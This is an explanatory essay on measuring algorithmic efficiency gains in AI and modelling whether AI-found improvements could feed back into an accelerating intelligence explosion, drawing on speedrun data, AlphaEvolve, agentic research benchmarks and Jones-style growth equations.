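Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That equals about 36 successive gains of 1.2x, or roughly five a year. At the speedrun's average of 4.4% a step, it would take about 150 improvements. Since the speedrun accounts for a little over 30-fold, developers must have gained more than 20-fold before it began.

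Other estimates for GPT-2 differ because they count different things. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of Cunningham's, estimated a 707-fold improvement by comparing training times on the same hardware, so his figure includes faster number formats and better use of the chips. Gundlach estimates that the cost fell only about 75-fold, equivalent to 24 gains of 1.2x. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73, a factor of about 600. Karpathy's figure includes cheaper hardware, so if computing became about ten times cheaper, as Gundlach estimates it did by 2024, software and data contributed only a factor of about 60.

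Estimates of the yearly rate for AI as a whole vary even more. Many cover only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure is one of these, and they put the yearly rate at nearly 3x. In the oldest estimate, from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image recognition system had fallen 44-fold in seven years. More recent estimates try to cover every stage of development, including the training that follows pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5x a year in 2025. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study by Ho and other colleagues behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, put the gain at about 6x a year. Ho estimated 10x in February 2026.

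| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures | Period or date | Equivalent gains of 1.2x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | Training a GPT-2-sized model on fixed data | 2019–2026 | 2.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Pretraining at the largest budgets, rebuilt from experiments | 2012–2023 | 4.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | Pretraining, from published models | 2012–2023 | 5.7 |
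| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | All stages | Published 2025 | 6.9 |
| Amodei | 4x | An insider's guess | January 2025 | 7.6 |
| Ho and other colleagues | 6x | Ability across many benchmarks | Published December 2025 | 9.8 |
| Ho | 10x | All stages | Published February 2026 | 12.6 |

The rows that end in 2019 or 2023 describe a time when AI contributed little to its own development. The higher figures are more recent, but they also cover more, so the table does not show that progress sped up from 3x to 10x. Whitfill has argued that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high, because the models that seemed most efficient also tended to have the most compute.

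The gains are also uneven, which a yearly average doesn't show. In 2024 companies began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, to train models that reason at length before answering. Ho and a colleague estimated that this change was equivalent to using up to 10 times as much pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run. By that estimate, this one change provided as much as a year of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

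Another weakness of the recent estimates, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, is that outsiders are unsure how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024. An analyst who overestimates a model's compute will attribute to compute some of the progress that came from better algorithms, and underestimating it has the opposite effect.

### Many small pieces or a few deep insights

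The size of individual improvements was one of the main disagreements between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson thought most innovation consists of many small pieces, as with Engelbart's tools, and expected the same of minds. On this view, an intelligent system's capability comes mainly from its many useful methods and pieces of knowledge, and less from its overall design. No single team could then produce most of the improvements itself, which fits the gradual, widely shared progress Hanson expected.

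Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more than many small improvements. An insight, in his sense, makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, so it can help more than any number of separate fixes. He also pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans developed science. If a modest change in design had such a large effect once, an AI team that found the right change might get far ahead of everyone else.

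The speedrun fits Hanson's view. Dozens of people contributed, most of the speedup came from fairly ordinary ideas, and the one widely adopted breakthrough produced a smaller gain than several routine changes. But such contests favour small changes, because entrants must keep the task fixed and beat the last record on a small model. Gundlach, by contrast, takes the modest steps as a sign that small improvements alone add up slowly and that a few great algorithms explain the much faster progress at large scale.

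The move from LSTMs to Transformers is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Estimates of the gain at the time range from about 20x to 77x, well above the largest that Amodei mentions. Some of that gain may come from counting several improvements as one. Gundlach and colleagues compared a Transformer with the kind of plain LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012, so their estimate includes everything developed in between. For example, translation systems had already used attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, for several years.

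Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the team that finds the insight pulling ahead, which did not happen with the Transformer. The Google researchers who developed it published the design in 2017, and OpenAI used it the following year for its first GPT model. A company that found something as valuable today might well keep it secret, leaving its rivals to rediscover it.

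## Improvements to AI found by AI systems

People found nearly all the improvements described so far. AI systems now find some too, usually small ones, by automated trial and error. An AI can improve other programs this way without getting better at improving them, so not all of these cases involve a feedback loop.

### Propose, test, keep or discard

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent to work on nanochat, his own program for training small language models. The agent repeated the same steps:

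1. Read the training program and the record of earlier experiments.
2. Change something in the program.
3. Train a small model with the changed program for about five minutes.
4. Score the model with a test that the agent cannot alter.
5. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a 1.12x speedup, or about 0.6% per change, so all 20 together were worth less than a single 1.2x improvement. One of them added a scaling factor that Karpathy had overlooked. The program was already well tuned when the agent started. GitLink's copy of the project's notes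 gives a time of 3.04 hours for the end of January, so earlier changes had made it 1.5 times faster within weeks.

About 97% of the experiments failed, which hardly mattered because each took five minutes and nobody had to judge the results. The cost of an improvement found by trial and error is roughly

cost per improvement = cost of one test / share of tests that succeed

Karpathy's agent needed 35 tests for each improvement, or just under three hours of computing at five minutes a test. If each test had been a week-long training run, the same success rate would have meant 35 weeks of computing per improvement. The method therefore suits problems where a computer can check an answer quickly, such as making a program run faster. It works much less well for new network designs, because a five-minute test on a small model would miss most of the benefit of a design like the Transformer.

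Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and released the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at trying different settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records set by people to keep improving.

### A much faster kernel and a slightly faster training run

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applies trial and error to larger programs, including some that the company uses to build its Gemini models. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores any version. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and gives it to a Gemini model, along with other versions as examples. The model writes an edit, the scoring code runs the result, and the new version goes into the database with its score.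 Because AlphaEvolve keeps many versions, a later edit can build on one that is not currently the best. It runs easy tests first so that it spends little compute on bad versions.

AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the size, using half of a collection of shapes from real use and keeping the other half for a final test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

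These two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have made training only about 1.06 times as fast. A laboratory would need about 18 gains of 1% to equal one 1.2x improvement, and about 110 to make training three times as efficient, which is roughly one year of progress by some estimates.

AlphaEvolve's other gains for Google were also modest overall. A machine in a data centre sometimes runs out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity. It also simplified a circuit in a new AI chip, although the standard tools found the same simplification later in the design process.

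The engineering time AlphaEvolve saves may matter more than the 1% it cut from Gemini's training time. Novikov and colleagues report that kernel tuning now takes days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering work, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the old figure as "weeks". Engineers can spend the time saved on other improvements. Still, Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that going from one version of AlphaEvolve to a better one takes months.

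A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's engineers regularly used the system to design AI chips, and the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had already tuned heavily.

### One speed test for successive models

Room for improvement in the starting code matters even more in a test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests confirms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours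 to reach 4x.

A speedup of 52x equals about 22 successive gains of 1.2x, while the earlier model's speedup equals about 6. But Anthropic cautions that this is not a speedup of real training and that its size depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Schardl's matrix program, for example, could be sped up by more than 50,000x from its first Python version but by only 2.4x from its final version. The test does show that newer models search much better than older ones when given the same code and goal.

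Anthropic also gave Claude agents the more open-ended problem of finding ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, however. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so a good score on a small test is only partial evidence of a useful improvement.

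### How well AI chooses experiments

Trying 700 small changes requires little judgement when each test takes five minutes. Choosing the right tests matters more as they take longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The AI model under test decides which experiments to run, describes each one in words, and draws conclusions from the results. A second AI model, the same one in every trial, writes the code and runs it. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training text and making models resist malicious prompts, and each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100 chip.

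Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the models were compared with the best attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach some score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier on that task was 2x. This multiplier applies to the computing power spent on experiments, so it describes how good the researcher is, unlike the compute multipliers in earlier sections, which describe how good a discovery is.

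Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3x. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15x to 4.37x, mostly because results differed so much between tasks. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The final results improved much more slowly. Measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours, the best models doubled their performance every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true if each further gain on a task is harder than the last. A model that matches the expert's final score after 17 hours may not improve much in the remaining 23. If the same holds in real laboratories, AI that chooses experiments far more efficiently will speed up research by less than its efficiency multiplier.

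The tasks also favour AI because they come with a fast, reliable score. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14x to 0.057x, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the score, so this comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The experts were also more careful to rule out luck. The best of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment.

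None of the ideas was very original. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 final submissions by how much they departed from published work. Most tuned a known method or combined several, some modified one, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. The lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish AI from people on this test, and may have more to do with what anyone can do in 40 hours of chip time on one problem.

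AI is worse at judging research when no experiment settles the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between researchers. Anthropic found a similar weakness using records of its own researchers' work. In 64% of 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a second AI judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

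### Improving a program or improving the improver

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate the thing that changes from the process that changes it. They write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is the current version of a program or model, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it works, and Iₖ is the improver, whatever proposes, tests and selects changes. The program or model can get better for many rounds while the improver stays the same. Liu and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement only when the improver gets better too.

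Yudkowsky's compiler optimises its own code once and then stops improving. This is a case where X changes and I does not, because the compiler gets faster but no better at finding optimisations. Suppose an unoptimised copy takes ten minutes to compile its own source code, and the new copy runs 1.25 times as fast. The new copy takes eight minutes, but it applies the same rules to the same source code, so it produces an exact copy of itself, and further rounds change nothing.

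Speed helps a trial-and-error search more than it helps the compiler, because a faster AI can test more ideas in a day. But if the AI can only think of a limited set of useful changes, working faster just uses them up sooner. Karpathy's agent made the program 1.12 times as fast in two days. If it could repeat that every two days, the program would be about a billion times as fast after a year, which is impossible. The 700 experiments also didn't make the agent better at research, because they improved a small model that played no part in the search.

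AlphaEvolve does have a feedback loop, because the faster kernels it finds help train later Gemini models, which can run later versions of AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse with a small model alone than with a mixture of small and large ones, so better models should help it find better improvements. But a 1% saving in training time makes the next Gemini only very slightly better, which adds very little to the next search.

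The Anthropic and TasteVal results show that AI systems have become much better at improving AI within a year or so. Neither test shows how much of that progress came from changes found by earlier AI models, and most of it may have come from human researchers and larger computing budgets. A strong feedback loop would require AI-found changes to account for a large part of each new model's gain in research ability.

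### Growth spurts

A strong loop could still be temporary. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the model by Cunningham and colleagues produces "growth spurts" that stall when the other parts become the limit. For example, if AI improves the processes that use 90% of a training run's compute and nobody improves the other 10%, training can become at most ten times as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating on its own. When the compute costs of the two parts add, it becomes

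a + b × s − (1 − s) > 1

where s is the share of compute that the improvable part currently uses. The number a describes how past progress on that part affects further progress, and equals 1 if each further percentage gain is neither easier nor harder to find. The number b is the percentage by which research on that part speeds up when training as a whole becomes 1% more efficient and the AI gets better as a result. As AI shrinks the improvable part, s falls, which weakens the loop in two ways: b × s gets smaller and the subtracted term gets larger.

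If a and b are both 1, the condition simplifies to s > ½, so progress accelerates only while the improvable part uses more than half of the compute. The table shows this case over time, starting with AI making the improvable part more efficient at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year.

| Overall efficiency | Months since start | Improvable part's share of compute | Doubling time at the current rate (months) |
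|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 80% | 10 |
| 4 | 22 | 60% | 7 |
| 5 | 24 | 50% | 7 |
| 8 | 30 | 20% | 10 |
| 9.9 | 38 | 1% | 168 |

The first doubling takes 14 months, the second about 8 and the third about 7, and there is no fourth. For two years, progress looks just like the start of an intelligence explosion. If AI becomes able to improve the remaining 10%, a new spurt can begin, and if that happens before the first spurt fades, the two could merge into one longer acceleration.

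A spurt of improvement can end even sooner when there is little room to improve. The Gemini kernel took up 5% of training time. If a kernel with that share could at most double in speed, reaching that limit would cut total training time by only 2.5%.

The stall happens only if the total resources used are the sum of what the two parts use. If the parts' efficiencies multiply instead, a 1% gain in one part makes the whole 1% more efficient, and neglecting the other part slows progress but doesn't cap it. Training works in both ways. The running times of different kernels add up, but the speedup from halving the number of training steps multiplies with the speedup from faster kernels.

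How long a spurt would last also depends on how much of AI research consists of problems whose solutions can be tested with little compute. Anthropic argues that most of the research is like this, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mainly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. But the two changes that account for most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction helped mainly at large scale, where each test takes a lot of compute. Even if AI took over all the routine work between such changes, people might still determine how fast the largest gains come.

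## When improvements speed up the search for further improvements

An improvement to AI makes AI more useful to researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. Progress accelerates only if AI's usefulness grows fast enough to outweigh this growing difficulty. Economists had an equation for how ideas get harder to find long before AI could do research, and Cunningham and colleagues build their model by adding AI's help to that equation.

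### Ideas that get harder to find

The equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of increase, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the staff usually less than doubles the output. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses economists' nicknames for these effects, "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

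Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = δ × R^λ / A^β

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a fixed staff raises efficiency from 1 to 2 in the first year. The same staff will raise it from 2 to 3 in the second year and from 3 to 4 in the third, so growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. Steady percentage growth requires an ever larger research effort, a pattern economists have found in industries from farming to semiconductors.

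Growth is steady when R^λ and A^β rise equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore

return to research = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The return also determines how much a lasting change in research effort affects efficiency. If a laboratory permanently doubles its effort, progress speeds up at first, then slows to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. By then, efficiency is 2^(λ/β) times what it would otherwise have been. With a return of 1, it is twice as high.

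### Adding AI to the research effort

Let H stand for the outside inputs, meaning people and the computing power for experiments, and suppose that research effort is R = H × A^φ. The exponent φ is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. It is a product of two elasticities, because better efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models contribute more to research:

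φ = elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency

The extra research effort then produces extra efficiency, at a rate given by the return to research. Multiplying all three together gives the feedback strength F:

F = return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency

For example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.2%, and the return to research is 1.5. Then F is 0.6, so each 1% gain in efficiency eventually causes a further 0.6%.

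Putting R = H × A^φ into the growth equation, and using F = λφ/β, gives

g = δ × H^λ × A^(β(F − 1))

If the outside inputs stay constant, F alone determines whether growth speeds up. When F is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. When F is 1, A drops out of the equation and growth is exponential. When F is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency, so growth keeps accelerating. The imaginary laboratory had an F of 1, because its ideas got harder to find at just the rate that cancelled the AI's help.

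Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the three cases with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

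| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | Progress speeds up |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, even the last, where each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Progress still speeds up there because the number of researchers doubles each time. Taken literally, the last row implies infinite efficiency after eight months, so F must eventually fall.

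F can change as AI advances, so a value above 1 today shows only that progress is accelerating today. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts growth as an explosion only if the acceleration continues however far the technology advances, so the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe would not qualify.

Efficiency also need not accelerate in everything AI does. The loop runs only through abilities that help with AI research, such as optimising code. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in these "narrow" abilities could accelerate while progress in the broader abilities that matter to the economy does not, for instance because those depend on scarce data.

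### What weak feedback adds

Feedback can contribute a great deal even when F is below 1. Suppose a laboratory makes its research effort s times as large for good. Without feedback, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of s^return. With feedback, that gain makes AI more useful, which causes a further gain F times as large on a logarithmic scale. The further gain causes another that is F² times as large as the original, and so on. These gains add up to

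1 + F + F² + F³ + … = 1/(1 − F)

so the eventual rise in efficiency is

s^(return/(1 − F))

The same multiplier applies to growth. If the outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is

g = return × growth rate of outside inputs / (1 − F)

Removing the feedback loop removes the division by (1 − F), which leaves a fraction 1 − F of the long-run growth rate. The loop therefore accounts for the remaining fraction F, so F can be used to compare RSI with the ordinary accumulation of improvements. If F is below 0.5, accumulation would contribute more to long-run growth. If F is between 0.5 and 1, feedback would contribute more, although progress would still depend on growing outside inputs.

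| F | Long-run growth compared with no feedback | Eventual effect of a lasting 1.2x rise in research effort, if the return is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1.20x |
| 0.2 | 1.25x | 1.26x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.44x |
| 0.8 | 5x | 2.49x |
| 0.9 | 10x | 6.19x |

The multiplier rises steeply near 1, so a small error in F matters little at 0.2 and a great deal at 0.9.

A single lucky discovery, by contrast, gives only a temporary lead over the old trend when F is below 1. Suppose a laboratory finds a 1.2x improvement months before it normally would. Its AI becomes more useful, but the easiest remaining ideas are now harder than they would have been. The difficulty outweighs the help, so progress runs a little slower than usual and the lead shrinks. If the outside inputs triple every year and λ is 1, about half of the lead disappears in seven or eight months. Feedback does not change how long this takes,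 because it also makes the trend steeper.

The lead fades because researchers would have found the idea anyway. But an improvement from outside the usual pool of ideas, such as a technique borrowed from another field, may not make the remaining ideas harder to find. If it doesn't, the laboratory keeps the gain and feedback enlarges it, so a 1.2x improvement eventually becomes 1.2^(1/(1 − F)), or 1.44x if F is 0.5.

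### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists use a similar threshold. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, an outbreak grows, and if each infects fewer than one, it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI improvements in the same way:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

A small gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity in proportion to a. Only a fraction χ of that potential benefits the next models after testing, approval and training. The gain also makes further progress harder, in proportion to σ. If the exponents in the Jones equation are constant, χa corresponds to λφ and σ corresponds to β, so the reproduction number equals F. A small lead over the trend grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below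 1.

In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing whether it sustains itself. A rapid rise in AI ability is therefore poor evidence that the threshold for self-sustaining progress is near. A system just above that threshold may also accelerate too slowly at first for anyone to notice.

Burtsev illustrates weak feedback with an invented scenario, meant to show the mechanism rather than forecast dates. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With feedback that never reaches the threshold, human-level AI arrives 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence 22 years earlier. The superintelligence date moves much further because the gains have more time to build on one another.

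The threshold can also apply to a group of laboratories. Suppose there are two, and each 1% gain at either one eventually causes a further 0.6% gain there and a 0.5% gain at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because each 1% gain causes further gains that total 1.1% across the two. Sharing research therefore affects takeoff speed, and figures for a single company would not include this effect. Secrecy would weaken it, although secrecy might also leave one laboratory far ahead.

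### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate each part of F. For the return to research, they use Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. Research effort grew about as fast, with staff numbers at leading companies rising two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives a return of about 1.

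For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the ECI. Models trained with more compute score higher, by about 6.5 points each time compute rises by a factor of 2.72, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. (The elasticity is 6.5 if capability is defined as e raised to the power of the ECI score, where e is about 2.72.)

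The effect of capability on research is the hardest part to estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed about another recent model, Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

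With a return of 1, F reaches 1 when each ECI point raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 9% with this threshold and conclude that the feedback is probably too weak so far to sustain an acceleration.

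Their published figures can also be used to calculate how much such feedback would add:

F = 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

Long-run growth would then be about 2.4 times as fast as without feedback. If outside inputs alone would triple efficiency each year, adding feedback would make it grow about 14-fold a year (3^2.4). A lasting 1.2x rise in research effort would first raise efficiency 1.2-fold, and feedback would then multiply it by further factors of about 1.11, 1.06, 1.04 and so on, for a total of about 1.55. Feedback would account for 59% of the long-run growth rate, and ordinary accumulation for the other 41%.

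Growth would rise to the higher rate gradually. If feedback of this strength began suddenly and λ were 1, the growth rate would be about 1.6 times its old level after one year and 2.1 times after two. Delays between finding an improvement and using it would slow the rise further.

### How far to trust the 9%

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because staff were judging their own productivity. It also describes only people's work, while research effort includes computing power for experiments, which AI does not speed up in the same way. For both reasons, the average gain per point was probably below 9%.

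But the latest gain per point may be well above the average. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they think the gain per point is rising. The average over all 16 points would be the same if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine, in which case each of those nine would have added more than 15%, enough to pass the threshold.

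Companies' research spending gives a rough check on whether the 15% threshold is passed. Under the paper's assumptions, one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers of the old quality. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. At the top of the range, this share would have to exceed about half to pass the threshold. At the bottom, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers would fall just short. However, the range rests on a 2023 study, and there are no public data on how much companies spend this way. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that any figure would soon be out of date.

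The return to research is almost as uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth run from about 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all stages of development. Keeping the other figures the same gives these results:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | F | Long-run growth compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.3x |
| 3x | 1.00 | 0.59 | 2.4x |
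| 6x | 1.63 | 0.95 | 22x |
| 10x | 2.10 | 1.23 | Growth keeps accelerating |

The last two rows probably overstate F. The higher growth estimates are more recent, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since AI began doing much of the coding. Some of the recent growth may also come from the feedback loop, so using it to estimate the return would count the loop twice. The original threefold figure avoids most of this problem because it covers a period that ended in 2023.

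The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this, since the largest gains depended on scale. The calculation also leaves out growth in training compute, which makes models more capable and so would speed up research for as long as it continued.

Other feedback loops could strengthen the effect. More efficient ways of running models let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. More capable AI also brings in money for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would alone. The economic loop is slower because building data centres takes time.

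Two of the researchers who produced the calibration called it "very loose" and a first draft in the METR note, and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing that feedback could contribute more than half of long-run growth and still be well below the threshold.

### Estimates of the return to research

If AI takes over all AI research, a 1% gain in the efficiency of running AI would provide 1% more AI researchers on the same chips. If research effort depends only on their number, φ is 1 and F equals the return. Eth and Davidson's explosion threshold is therefore a return of 1, meaning that doubling total research doubles software quality.

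Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way of checking this. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the return is above 1, and fully automated research should accelerate. Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had made for five kinds of software:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of the return |
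|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

They considered computer vision the most relevant to advanced AI. The central estimate for computer vision is above the threshold of 1, but the 5th to 95th percentile range, 0.8 to 2.4, extends below it.

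Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains that these figures don't fully capture. They thought better ways of using a finished model might double the return, because those gains multiply with the gains from better training. Entirely new abilities might double it again. They settled on a range of 1 to 4. But past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, so Eth and Davidson halved the range to 0.5 to 2 for research on a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and they change the result by more than most of the measured fields differ from one another.

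The data have problems too. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. If the average researcher also became better, effort grew faster than headcount and the true return is lower than estimated. An influx of less experienced people would have the opposite effect. The computer vision estimate also describes the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one. The two costs often fall together, but not necessarily at the same rate.

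Some of the gains may not come from research effort. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data, and much of the measured gain might come from using a few scale-dependent inventions at ever larger scales. If growing compute produced part of the gain, crediting that part to researchers makes the return on research effort look too high.

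*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the return is also lower when only some inputs, such as labour, increase than when labour, data and compute all increase. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put yearly growth at about 3-fold for efficiency, 2.3-fold for staff at AI laboratories and 3.7-fold for compute. With two thirds of the weight on compute, these figures give a return of about 0.96. If only labour grows, the effective return falls to about a third of that. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that if labour cannot easily substitute for compute, research effort has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are.

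Forecasters have still needed a value for these returns. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, uses 1.25, based on the same group of Epoch AI estimates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but treats returns high enough for explosive growth as plausible and worth preparing for. That seems fair, since most of the estimates' ranges include 1.

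### Two different quantities called r

Eth and Davidson use r for the return to research, λ/β. Ord uses r for the exponent in the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

where k is a constant. If AI does all the research and its amount of labour rises in proportion to its efficiency, then Ord's r is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, so they agree on whether growth accelerates, but they usually have different values. In *GATE*, for example, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32. The return is 0.4/0.32 = 1.25, while Ord's exponent is 1 + 0.4 − 0.32 = 1.08.

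Confusing the exponent with the return can greatly exaggerate the speed of an explosion. For any exponent r above 1, efficiency in Ord's equation reaches infinity after a time equal to 1/(r − 1) divided by the initial growth rate. If efficiency initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, an exponent of 1.08 gives 12.5 years. Using the return of 1.25 instead would give only four years.

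### Why the loop may converge

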